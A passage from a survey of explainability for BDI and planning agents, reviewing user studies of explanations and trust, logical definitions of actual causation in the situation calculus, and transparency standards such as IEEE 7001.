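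Based on these results, the researchers programmed a robot to explain an action only if the action is not on a list of those the user would expect next. After explaining an action once, the robot adds it to the list. The researchers did not test this robot with users.

### Contrastive, full or no explanation

Winikoff's 2026 experiment is the most thorough test of BDI explanations so far. It compares full explanations with the shorter contrastive ones and includes a group that received no explanation. Software generated both kinds of explanation from a goal-plan tree, and Winikoff put them into English by hand.

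Of 161 people who responded online, 30 failed at least one attention check. Winikoff excluded another 27 because their answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent. This left 104 people in three groups of roughly equal size, who received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Each person read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and chose between them:

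| What the system did | Contrastive explanation | What the full explanation added | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Its goals, and that it had not collected everything yet | Contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | Its goals | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Its goals, and that the first side was ready | Full |
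| Moved towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Its goal, its low battery, and that it had no new requests | Full |
| Gave supplies to a first responder | It was there with the supplies and had not delivered them yet | Its goals, and that its battery was not low and it had no new requests | No significant preference |
| Moved towards the depot | It was not at the depot and did not have the supplies | Its goals, and that it had not delivered the supplies, its battery was not low and it had no new requests | No significant preference |

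Winikoff suggests that people disliked some contrastive explanations because they had a different foil in mind. The spatula explanation explains why the robot did not flip the pancake by throwing it, but someone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment would want to know that the first side was ready. The contrastive explanation for the drone's move towards the charging station also fits this conjecture, because it explains why the drone did not charge immediately but leaves out the low battery. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users name the foil.

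The results for trust were more consistent. Contrastive explanations led to significantly higher trust than full ones for both systems. These are the median scores on a five-point scale:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Search-and-rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the two medians for full explanations are the other way round, but they are the lowest in either case.)

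Neither kind of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. Contrastive explanations could therefore have done better than full ones because full explanations reduce trust, rather than because contrastive ones increase it. With only about 35 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

Winikoff also asked how confident people were that the system had done what it should. In the first two scenarios, people given contrastive explanations were more confident than people given full ones. In the spatula and charging-station scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less confident than people given none, even though these were the two scenarios in which people who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the full one. Asking people which explanation they preferred would therefore have been a poor way to choose one that inspires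 confidence.

The groups given full and contrastive explanations did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail. People with contrastive explanations felt that they understood the system better in only one of Winikoff's six scenarios. That result was only just significant (p = 0.04), and with six scenarios tested, it could easily be due to chance.

Winikoff speculates that full explanations may have reduced confidence because they were too long or complex. Kaptein and colleagues had earlier found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, and suggested that the explanations told people what they already knew. The same could be true of Winikoff's experiment, where the description of the second scenario, for example, had already told everyone that there was no mixer. Most of the actions were also fairly ordinary,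 and the kitchen study suggests that people mainly want explanations when they are surprised.

The wording of the explanations may have mattered too. In the last two scenarios, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but it gives guiding a first responder as its goal in the full explanations. The contrastive explanations do not contain this mismatch, which may partly explain why they led to more trust in the drone. None of the explanations included a valuing, so the experiment did not test the element that people liked most in the earlier survey.

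People who trusted technology in general also tended to trust both systems more, with correlations of 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone. Winikoff and Sidorenko had found a similar correlation of 0.46 for SAM.

Both of Winikoff's systems acted sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust was appropriate. But the experiment could not show whether an explanation would help people notice a mistake. An explanation that made people trust a system more regardless of how well it acted would have appeared equally successful.

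### Can people judge a plan better with an explanation?

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether people could judge plans correctly after model reconciliation. In their scenario, a robot searches a damaged building, and a human commander outside has an old map that does not show which paths have since been blocked or opened. An explanation consists of corrections to this map.

In the first study, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. The 12 participants who had to show only that each plan worked and was optimal mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10, who were also asked to use as little information as possible, mostly marked the smallest set of corrections that made the plan optimal. People could therefore produce minimal explanations like the algorithm's, but usually did not unless asked.

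Participants generally agreed that corrections to the map were necessary, but were less sure they were sufficient. Some added comparisons with the cost of other routes. Others left out corrections that the commander could work out by watching the robot, such as that a corridor it goes through is not blocked.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they had to decide whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one, and each explanation cost them 5. An explanation contained one of three sets of corrections:

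- all the differences between the maps;
- the smallest set that made the plan optimal;
- only those that concerned actions in the plan.

The third kind of explanation sometimes showed only that the plan would work. In those cases, Chakraborti and colleagues counted "workable" as the right answer, because the participant had no proof that the plan was optimal. People who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly with all three kinds. Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

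This is better evidence of understanding than asking people whether they understand. But every participant could get explanations, so the study does not show how much the explanations improved their answers. The researchers warned participants of a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that could not work, but never showed them such a plan. The two models differed only in the map, so the results may not apply to a missing precondition or a wrong action cost.

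The same study tested a way to avoid explanations, in which the robot chooses a plan that already looks optimal on the commander's map. Participants asked for far fewer explanations of these plans, but they still asked about a third of the time. The plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the plans that were best on the robot's own map. A minimal explanation of the robot's best plans needed 2.5 corrections on average.

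Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, did include plans that failed. They asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. A PDDL planner produced correct plans every time, while half of the plans from a language model, the now outdated GPT-4o, were wrong. Each person judged two plans under each of four conditions:

| Source of the plans | Average number judged correctly, out of 2 |
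|---|---|
| PDDL planner | 1.76 |
| Language model | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanations | 1.76 |
| Language model that rewrites part of the plan on request | 1.38 |

Explanations significantly improved people's judgement of the language model's plans, but this may only show that people used the answer they had just been given. At the start of each explanation, people learned whether the plan was correct, and they then decided whether to accept it. Without explanations, they had to decide before knowing whether it was correct.

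Explanations did not significantly change trust in the language model. People trusted the PDDL planner much more. After they learned whether its plans were correct, their trust in it averaged 6.27 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the language model. This higher trust was warranted, and the planner gave no explanations. When the language model could rewrite its plans, people's trust rose slightly and their judgement got slightly worse. Neither change was significant, but Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the rewritten plans too much.

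### Satisfaction with planning tools

Other planning studies let people explore a plan by asking several questions. In Krarup and colleagues' second study, 20 volunteers imagined working in a warehouse and questioned its robots' plan through model restriction. Everyone saw each new plan beside the original, but the software coloured the differences and highlighted the costs for only half the volunteers.

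The group with highlighting asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 in the other group. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. Krarup and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.0000001 for the difference. Such a small value is implausible for 20 people and suggests that they counted each questionnaire answer separately, which would exaggerate the certainty.

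People in the study liked the highlighting. The study doesn't show whether planning again helped them understand the plan, because both groups saw the new plans. In their comments, participants asked for explanations in sentences, pictures of what the robots were doing, and the reasons for particular actions.

In a study by Fouilhé and colleagues, participants considered the language-model interface more helpful than templates, but it barely affected how many of them found the best possible combination of goals (about 15% with the language model and 14% with templates).

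With the language model, people who asked more questions tended to do better (a correlation of 0.33), but this was not true with templates. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations help people who use them actively. But more motivated people may have both asked more questions and worked harder on the task. The program suggested 62% of the questions people asked, after a pilot study in which many had struggled to think of any.

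Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations, relying instead on a 2022 study by Eifler and colleagues that found explanations of goal conflicts were more effective than none.

### Which kind of agent explains itself better?

No published experiment appears to have tested explanations from a BDI agent and a PDDL planning agent on the same task. Chen and colleagues compared a PDDL planner with a language model rather than a BDI agent, and they explained only the language model's plans.

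The separate studies cannot settle the question because they compared different things:

| Study | Comparison | Main measures | Group without explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winikoff and Sidorenko | Five explanations of one choice by a BDI agent | Ratings and preference | No |
| *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* | Six kinds of BDI explanation | Usefulness and demand for explanations | No |
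| Winikoff (2026) | Full, contrastive and no BDI explanations | Preference, trust and belief that the system acted correctly | Yes |
| Chakraborti and colleagues (2018) | Three kinds of correction to a map | Judgement of the plan, satisfaction and trust | No |
| Krarup and colleagues | Two ways of displaying alternative plans | Satisfaction | No |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | A language model and templates | Value of the chosen goals, and helpfulness | No |

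Krarup and colleagues found a median satisfaction of 4 out of 5 among people who had used a planning tool for over 20 minutes. Winikoff found a median trust of 3.5 out of 5 among people who had read three short stories about a robot. Because the studies measured different responses to different experiences, the higher score does not show that planning agents explain themselves better.

The coffee task would allow a direct comparison, because both agents fetch their own card and go to the kitchen. Researchers could show everyone the same behaviour and randomly assign them one of three answers to the question of why the agent did not borrow a colleague's card:

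- *BDI agent:* it had its own card and preferred it.
- *Planning agent:* borrowing a card would have raised the cost from 4 to 5.
- *No explanation.*

Researchers could then ask people to predict what the agent would do if its own card were missing. To test whether people's trust was warranted, they would have to include some scenarios in which the agent makes a mistake, such as going to the kitchen because it wrongly believes that Ann is out.

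## How can the causes of an agent's actions and goals be defined in logic?

Several of the methods described so far trace an agent's behaviour back to earlier events, but each has its own rule for which events matter. Ex-Plan, for example, looks for the event that ruled out an alternative. Logicians study the general problem of actual causation, which is to determine which events in a history produced a particular effect. The problem concerns single events, such as the dropped match that started a certain fire, rather than general laws about matches and fires.

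Since 2018, researchers in Canada have developed a definition of actual causes within histories of actions and extended it to effects on an agent's mind, such as a new intention.

### When a second cause stands ready

The obvious test is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first, but this fails when a backup would have produced the same effect. Suppose the coffee agent fetched its own card and made coffee in the kitchen. Without its own card, it would have borrowed a colleague's and got coffee anyway. By this test, fetching its card did not cause it to get coffee, although it used that card to get it. Philosophers call this problem preemption.

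In the standard example, as given in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw is just as accurate, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown.

Halpern and Pearl deal with such cases by describing the story with variables and equations. In *Causes and Explanations*, they point out that variables for the two throws and the bottle are not enough, because such a model cannot distinguish this story from one in which both rocks hit at once. They therefore add a variable for each hit:

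```
SuzyHits   =  SuzyThrows
BillyHits  =  BillyThrows and not SuzyHits
Shatters   =  SuzyHits or BillyHits
```

Their definition has gone through several versions. In the version by Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an event is a cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the effect both happened.
2. If we change the event while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values, the effect does not happen.
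3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we may hold `BillyHits` at "no". If we then suppose that Suzy did not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw does not count as a cause under the same method. Without his throw, the bottle would survive only if Suzy's rock had missed, and the definition does not let us suppose that because her rock actually hit.

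For the coffee agent, we can hold fixed that it did not borrow a card. If it had not fetched its own card, it would then have had no card and so no coffee. Fetching its card was therefore a cause of its having coffee.

Somebody still has to find the right variables to hold fixed. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds them automatically and picks out Billy's miss. In *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, Khan and Soutchanski (2019) make a more basic criticism, that researchers have built most such definitions around a few simple examples and checked them only against intuition. The equations also have no built-in notion of time, so the modeller has to encode that Suzy's rock arrived first.

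### Writing a planning model as a history

The situation calculus is a logical language in which the order of events is explicit. A situation is a history of actions. The constant *S₀* is the initial situation, before any action, and *do(a, s)* is the situation that results from performing action *a* in situation *s*. All change comes from actions, which include events in nature.

A modeller writes one axiom for each action, stating when it is possible, and one for each fluent, stating when it is true after an action. For the kitchen plan, these include:

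```
Poss(getOwnCard, s)          ≡  ownCard(s)
Poss(goto(x), s)             ≡  ∃y (at(y, s) ∧ y ≠ x)
Poss(getCoffee(kitchen), s)  ≡  haveCard(s) ∧ at(kitchen, s)

haveCard(do(a, s))  ≡  a = getOwnCard ∨ a = getOthersCard ∨ haveCard(s)
at(x, do(a, s))     ≡  a = goto(x) ∨ (at(x, s) ∧ ¬∃y a = goto(y))
```

The last line means that the agent is at *x* after an action if it has just gone there, or if it was there already and the action was not a move.

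A classical planning model translates into this language directly:

| Planning model | Situation calculus |
|---|---|
| Initial state | Statements about *S₀* |
| Preconditions of an action | The axiom for when the action is possible |
| Effects of actions on a fluent | The axiom for when the fluent is true |
| Goal | A formula that must be true in the final situation |
| Valid plan | A situation in which every action was possible when the agent performed it, and in which the goal is true |

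Costs have no place in these axioms unless the modeller adds a fluent that keeps count of them.

### Tracing an effect back to its causes

Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, use such histories to define causes without holding any variables fixed. They consider it self-evident that if an action changes a condition from false to true, and no later action makes it false again, the action caused the condition to be true. To find earlier causes, they work out what had to be true just before that action for it to be possible and to have its effect. They then look for the action that made this new condition true, and repeat this step back to the start of the history.

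For the coffee plan, the steps are:

| Condition to explain | Action that made it true |
|---|---|
| The agent has coffee. | `getCoffee(kitchen)` |
| It has a card and is in the kitchen. | `goto(kitchen)` |
| It has a card and is somewhere other than the kitchen. | `getOwnCard` |
| It owns a card and is somewhere other than the kitchen. | None, because this was true at the start |

All three actions are therefore causes of the agent's having coffee. The causal links in a plan contain much the same information, but they explain the agent's fetching the card by showing what the card was for, whereas this definition identifies the actions that led to the coffee.

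The definition also handles the wasteful plan in which the agent goes to the shop on its way to the kitchen. Going to the kitchen requires only that the agent be somewhere else, which was already true at its desk, so the trip to the shop is not a cause. Under the rules of Seegebarth and colleagues, that trip was necessary. But this result depends on how the modeller writes the action. If the modeller specified a move's starting place as well as its destination, as in PDDL, the trip would be a cause here too.

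Preemption is not a problem for this definition, which depends only on what happened. In an example that Batusov and Soutchanski take from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin poisons someone's coffee, and the victim drinks it and dies. A backup would have poisoned the coffee if the assassin had not. The causes of death are the poisoning and the drinking; the backup never acted and so has no role.

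They contrast this with a story in which an engineer switches a train onto the left of two tracks that soon rejoin. Other researchers had argued that the two stories have the same structure. Under this definition, flipping the switch did not cause the train to arrive, because the train could pass the junction whichever way the switch was set.

Batusov and Soutchanski's definition gives different results from Halpern's when either of two events would have been enough. Suppose an arsonist drops a match, lightning then strikes, and either could have started the forest fire. Batusov and Soutchanski count only the match as a cause, because it came first. Under Halpern's modified definition, neither event is a cause alone, but the two together are. Batusov and Soutchanski translate Halpern's models into the situation calculus and prove that an event is a cause by itself under Halpern's definition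 if it belongs to their causal chain in every order of events that the model allows. They also prove that it is part of a cause if it belongs to the chain in at least one such order.

Some researchers still want a definition that considers what would have happened otherwise. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2020) criticises the 2018 definition for not doing so. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) repairs the simple test. The repaired test replaces the cause, and every action whose effect the cause preempted, with an action that does nothing, and then checks whether the effect disappears.

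Suppose the coffee agent fetches its own card and then borrows a colleague's. It can still use the machine if we remove only the first action, but not if we remove both. Khan and colleagues developed their test for quantities that change continuously, such as temperature, where an action may take effect only after several unrelated actions. They prove that the test works if none of the conditions that drive the change held at the start and if the remaining actions are still possible.

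### Adding knowledge and goals

The axioms so far describe the world but not what an agent knows about it. To add knowledge, logicians use a relation *K* that links a situation to all the situations the agent thinks it could be in. The agent knows something if it is true in all of those situations. Belle's account of corrections, described earlier, separates truth from knowledge in a similar way.

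*Knowing Why* (Khan and Lespérance, 2021) uses this relation to define what an agent knows about causes. In its example, a robot drops a block, hardens it by rapid cooling (which also makes it fragile), then picks it up and drops it again, and the block ends up broken. If the block was sturdy at the start, the cooling and the second drop both caused the break. If it was already fragile, the first drop alone caused it.

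A robot that does not know whether the block was fragile therefore does not know the full list of causes. But if it knows that only glass blocks were fragile at the start, it can find out the causes by checking whether this one is glass.

Gaining knowledge can cause a physical effect. In another of their examples, a thief goes to a bank, queues, peeks at a customer's PIN, leaves the queue, steals the customer's card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. Withdrawing money requires knowing the PIN, so peeking is a cause of the thief having the money, as are going to the bank, stealing the card and making the withdrawal. Queuing and drinking coffee are not causes.

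Defining goals requires a further relation, which links a situation to possible futures. In an earlier model by Khan and Lespérance, an agent can have several conflicting goals, each with its own priority. For each goal, the relation identifies the futures in which the agent achieves it. The agent's intentions are the highest-priority goals that are compatible with each other and with what it knows. The axioms specify how goals change after each action, for example when the agent learns something or adopts a new goal.

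### A drone, a storm and a request

Khan combined these elements in a preliminary report, *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022), which treats changes in motivation as effects. *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Rostamigiv and Khan, 2023) gives an informal version and refers readers to a full formal one from the same year.

Their example has two rescue drones and a controller. Drone 1 can reach its destination through waypoint A or waypoint B, and no route connects the two waypoints. Its most important goal is to reach the destination, and a less important goal is to visit A on the way. There is a thunderstorm at A. The controller knows this but the drone doesn't. A drone can't fly to a place if it knows there is a storm there. The following then happens:

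1. Drone 1 takes off.
2. The controller informs it of the storm at A.
3. The controller asks it to visit B.
4. The controller informs drone 2 of the storm.
5. The controller makes the same request to drone 2.
6. Drone 1 flies to B.
7. Drone 1 flies on to its destination.

After step 5, drone 1 intends to visit B and no longer intends to visit A. According to Rostamigiv and Khan, the only cause of its intention to visit B is the request in step 3.

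To explain behaviour, they combine causes of physical effects with causes of intentions:

```
Action a explains effect φ if
    a is a cause of φ, or
    some other action b explains φ,
    the agent of b performed it with intention ψ,
    and a is a cause of that agent's having ψ.
```

The flight to B directly explains why drone 1 visited B. The request explains the visit indirectly, because it caused the intention behind the flight. By the same definition, taking off also explains the visit, since the drone had to be in the air to fly to B.

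Rostamigiv and Khan want to know why the drone visited B *rather than taking its usual route through A*, but the explanation omits the storm. An operator who asked this question would probably expect the answer to mention the storm.

The example also has the same structure as the two rocks, because either message alone would have sent the drone to B. If the controller had sent just the warning, B would have been the only route left to the destination. If it had sent just the request, the drone would have given up on A, because drones in this model adopt every request, even one that conflicts with their current intentions.

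Which message counts as the cause therefore depends on how intention is defined. In many logics of this kind, an agent intends whatever is true in all the futures that fit its chosen goals. After the warning, drone 1 reaches its destination only in futures where it goes through B. Under that definition, the warning had already produced the intention to go through B, so the request came too late to cause it. Rostamigiv and Khan's result seems to depend on a narrower definition, under which an agent does not automatically intend everything its goals require.

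The definition also relies on a separate program to identify the intention behind each action. Rostamigiv and Khan treat this program as a black box and assume that it returns the intention to visit B. It could just as reasonably return the intention to reach the destination. The drone had that intention from the start, so no action in the history caused it, and the explanation would omit the request.

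### What the definitions assume

The goal model requires a strict ranking of all an agent's goals, and the agent drops an intention whenever it gets the chance to pursue a conflicting goal with a higher priority. Rao and Georgeff gave their air traffic system intentions to avoid this kind of continual reconsideration. A BDI agent that persists with its current plan would therefore behave differently from the agent in the model.

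Khan and Lespérance's model also idealises knowledge, since every agent learns of every action as it happens and whatever an agent knows is true. The model therefore cannot represent a coffee agent that goes to the kitchen because it wrongly believes that Ann is out, which is the kind of behaviour a person might want explained. Khan and Soutchanski suggest replacing knowledge with beliefs that the agent can revise, but they leave this for later because it complicates the logic.

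Rostamigiv and Khan list further limits. They assume that every action has a single outcome and that the order of events is known, and they consider only causes that bring an effect about, not those that protect it afterwards. Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* allows actions to have more than one outcome. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, study settings where several agents choose their moves at the same time.

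For BDI agents, the biggest gap is that the histories contain actions but no plan selections. The model has no plan library, context conditions or record of failed plans. It could be used to show that arriving at the shop was a cause of an agent's having coffee, but not that the agent went there because its plan for office coffee had failed. Dennis and Oren start from the plans an agent selected, but their dialogue treats goals as ordinary beliefs. Rostamigiv and Khan knew of no earlier work that analysed the causes of an agent's motivation.

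A planning agent fits the logic better, since everything in its model except the costs can be translated. But the definition cannot explain why the agent used its own card rather than a colleague's, because borrowing a card is not in the history, so that question still requires model restriction.

### Is a cause also a reason?

An agent's reason for an action is a consideration that counted in favour of it from the agent's point of view. In the BDI explanations described earlier, reasons are desires, beliefs and valuings. Causes in the situation calculus are always actions, so they can't be reasons in this sense, but can at most bring reasons about.

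Some causes explain only how an event was possible. Taking off was a cause of drone 1's visit to B, but nobody would say that the drone visited B *because it had taken off* if asked why it went there. Similarly, the robot's first drop was a cause of the sturdy block's breaking, because the robot had to put the block down before it could pick it up again.

An agent's reasons can also be missing from the causes. Drone 1 flew to B in order to reach its destination, but this goal can't be a cause because only actions can be causes. The goal also has no cause in the history, because the drone had it before the history began. Batusov and Soutchanski attribute conditions that were true from the start to an unknowable cause hidden by the initial situation, and the same applies to a BDI agent's initial goal.

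The request is a harder case. A person who took a detour because a controller asked them to could give the request as their reason, but they would normally also have a reason to comply, such as trusting the controller or wanting to keep their job. Drone 1 has no such reason, because the axioms add any requested goal to its intentions, much as a trigger in a BDI program starts a plan. The request explains how the drone came to have its intention, but not why visiting B was worthwhile from the drone's point of view.

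Malle makes a similar distinction in the psychology of explanation. People mention both reasons and the causal history of those reasons, such as a person's upbringing or what someone told them earlier. The request belongs to the causal history. In Rostamigiv and Khan's account, the reason is the intention behind the flight, which comes from the black box. For a BDI agent, a program could read the intention from the execution trace instead of guessing it from behaviour, and then use the causal definition to find the event that produced the intention.

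## What would a formal account of transparency and explanation have to specify for each architecture?

A causal definition can identify the events that led the coffee agent to fetch its card, but not who should be able to find out about them (transparency) or what counts as a good answer when somebody asks (explanation).

Researchers often use "transparent" and "explainable" interchangeably, but *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) distinguishes them. It defines a transparent system as one that discloses elements such as its goals, beliefs and decisions, and an explainable system as one that also clarifies how these elements are related. For example, a rescue robot discloses a decision when it announces that it will search the kitchen, and explains the decision by adding that nobody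 has searched there yet.

BDI agents and planners are not automatically transparent or explainable. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that modern reasoning systems can hardly be called explainable just because they are symbolic. In AgentSpeak, for example, the formal definition that Winikoff and colleagues use for AgentSpeaX includes the relevant plans, the applicable plans and the plan under consideration in the state of a running agent. Explaining the agent's choice requires exactly this information, but it is in a temporary component used for a single reasoning cycle, so nobody can look it up later unless another program copies it.

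### Transparency as something to test

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents the draft of a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems from the IEEE, an international engineering association. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did or decided, and given in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to that stakeholder. The draft treats explainability as the part of transparency that concerns non-experts, and defines it as the extent to which they can access the system's internal state and decision-making.

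Verhagen and colleagues would count information about causes as explainability, so a requirement that an agent be "transparent" is ambiguous. A screen showing what the coffee agent is currently doing would meet this requirement under their definition, but not under the IEEE's.

The draft has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 to 5. To assess a system, one checks whether it has the feature that a level requires. For robots, two of the scales are roughly as follows:

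| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
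| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools for visualising the log |

The draft left level 5 for users undefined. The version in the table comes from the final standard, IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022), as summarized in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025).

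Level 4 for investigators responds to a problem with the data recorders in driverless cars, which, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, showed what had gone wrong but not why. A BDI agent with a full execution trace could reach this level, because the trace contains the conditions and preferences behind each plan selection.

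A planning agent is well placed to reach level 4 for users. If someone asks what it would do without its own card, it can remove `ownCard` from the initial state, plan again, and answer that it would borrow a colleague's. A BDI agent can check its context conditions against imagined beliefs, but to look further ahead it would have to know what its actions change. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a system can answer "what if" questions without being able to answer "why" questions.

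A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so a coffee robot with a manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a level for every group and choosing the levels according to the risks. In one of their examples, a company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals decides to log the robot's decisions but not the reasons for them, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

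Transparency can also conflict with privacy. The coffee agent often has to give Ann's absence as a reason, so anyone allowed to ask about its trips can find out when Ann was in her office. A specification therefore has to define which facts the agent stores and who may receive each one.

### Checking that explanations are reliable

A robot reaches level 3 for users if it has a function that answers "why" questions, but the standard does not specify how the function should work. Winikoff and colleagues designed their scoresheet to add such details. It covers how reliable a system's explanations are and what the developers have done to ensure this. Reliable explanations are those that correspond to the system's actual reasoning, a property called faithfulness in earlier sections.

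Explanations are highly reliable if they come directly from the component that made the decision, or from a log of what it did and considered. If they come from a separate model, the developers have to derive that model systematically and test it. One test is to look for two situations in which the system behaves differently even though everything its explanation mentions is the same in both. Suppose a coffee agent chooses at random between using its own card and borrowing one. On Monday it uses its own card and explains that it had one. On Tuesday it borrows a card although it still has its own, so having its own card cannot fully explain what it did on Monday.

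The scoresheet also records which questions a system can answer. Besides "why" and "what if" questions, these include "how to still be" questions, about what could change without affecting the result. For example, the planning agent could report that it would still use its own card if borrowing cost any amount above 1.

Winikoff and colleagues applied the scoresheet to six systems, including a service robot that can serve coffee and uses a planner similar to an HTN planner, and a BDI program for search-and-rescue drones. They rated the explanations of both as reliable because the information came directly from the planner and from the drones' logs. The robot's developers had to construct explanations by hand, while the BDI program generated them automatically. A developer could automate explanations for a planner too, so this difference is specific to these two programs. When the scoresheet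 was published, only its designers had used it.

### Proving that people can see an agent's state

Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, start from the IEEE definition and build transparency into the rules of CAN. The original rules delete an intention once it can go no further, whether it has succeeded or failed, so an observer cannot tell which happened. Archibald and colleagues give every external event an identifier and a status of pending, active, success or failure.

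They also estimate progress. Before the agent runs, a program lists every path through its goal-plan tree. Progress is the agent's position on its current path divided by the length of that path. In their example, an event *e₁* can be handled by plan *P₁* with two actions or plan *P₂* with three:

```
e₁, P₁, a₁, a₂          after a₁:            3/4 = 75%
e₁, P₂, a₃, a₄, a₅      after selecting P₂:  2/5 = 40%
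```

If *a₁* fails and the agent switches to *P₂*, its progress is therefore 40%. The estimate counts steps, not time, so a long walk counts as much as pressing a button.

Finally, the designer can write rules that direct a person's attention to important events. For example, a drone that retrieves objects returns to base if a sensor fails and parks if its engine fails. Once it believes it has parked, a rule gives it the task of sending its position to a human teammate.

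Because CAN has a formal definition, Archibald and colleagues could verify these features with a model checker, a program that examines every possible run. In every run of the drone's 44-state model, a completed intention eventually led to the status "success", a blocked one to "failure", and parking to the task of sending the position. Designers can therefore use this method to prove that a given program has certain transparency features, provided that it has no recursive plans.

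These features show what an agent is doing but not why. If the coffee agent found the kitchen machine broken and went to the shop, the status would stay "active" because the agent would still be handling the same request. The owner might notice a change in the progress estimate but would not learn that the machine was broken.

### What an explanation of a plan has to establish

In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues give a general form for explanations of plans. They describe a planner *A* that takes a problem Π and a required property τ, such as validity or optimality, and produces a plan π:

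`A : Π × τ ↦ π`

Someone asks "why π?" or "why not π′?", where π′ is the foil. An explanation has to enable them to work out that the planner yields π, and to verify one of two things:

- the planner does not yield π′; or
- the planner does yield π′, but π′ is no better than π by some criterion, such as cost.

If the person mentions only an action, the foils are all the plans that contain it. If they mention nothing, the foils are all other plans.

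A formal account would have to define "yield" more precisely. A planner usually returns a single plan, so if we take the form literally, "my planner did not return that one" would be an adequate answer about any foil. But Chakraborti and colleagues also write that an explanation should establish the property τ. This suggests a more useful reading, in which the planner yields every plan that has τ. If τ is optimality, the planner does not yield the plan with the colleague's card, because that plan costs 5 and another costs 4. If τ is validity, the planner does yield that plan, but the plan is no better than the agent's own.

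To verify that a plan of cost 4 is optimal, the person also needs to know that no plan costs less. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, developed certificates with which an independent program can check this. A certificate for a cost bound *B* contains a condition on states and the cost of reaching them, with proofs that:

1. the condition is true in the initial state, at cost 0;
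2. no action can make it false;
3. it is false for every state that contains the goal at a cost below *B*.

Together, these prove that no plan costs less than *B*. For the coffee task and *B* = 4, we can use the following condition:

- Ann is out, and the agent has no pod.
- If the agent has a card, it has spent at least 1.
- If it is away from its desk, it has spent at least 2.
- If it has a card and is away from its desk, it has spent at least 3.
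- If it has paid at the shop, it has spent at least 7.
- If it has coffee, it has spent at least 4.

One can check each action in turn. For example, the agent must have a card and be in the kitchen to use the kitchen machine, so it has already spent at least 3, and using the machine adds 1.

The published certificates express such conditions as inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, so that existing proof checkers can verify the certificates. Dold and colleagues adapted A*, a standard search algorithm, to produce certificates with modest overhead. But a certificate proves that a plan is optimal, not that the planner chose it for that reason. A planner that stops at the first valid plan might return an optimal one by chance.

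The general form could also cover BDI agents if we replaced the planner with the agent's rule for selecting plans. The person would then verify that this rule, applied to the agent's recorded beliefs, selects one plan and not the other. The clause about better and worse plans would apply only to agents that select plans by preference.

### A common list of requirements

The list below is a synthesis. Published methods each specify some of these things and leave others implicit. For either kind of agent, a formal account has to define:

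```
M   the agent model           x   the explanandum
R   the record of the run     f   the foil, if there is one
H   the explainee's model     E   the explanation, a set of factors
```

It also has to specify which explananda and foils it permits, and what makes a factor relevant. An explanation can then meet three standards:

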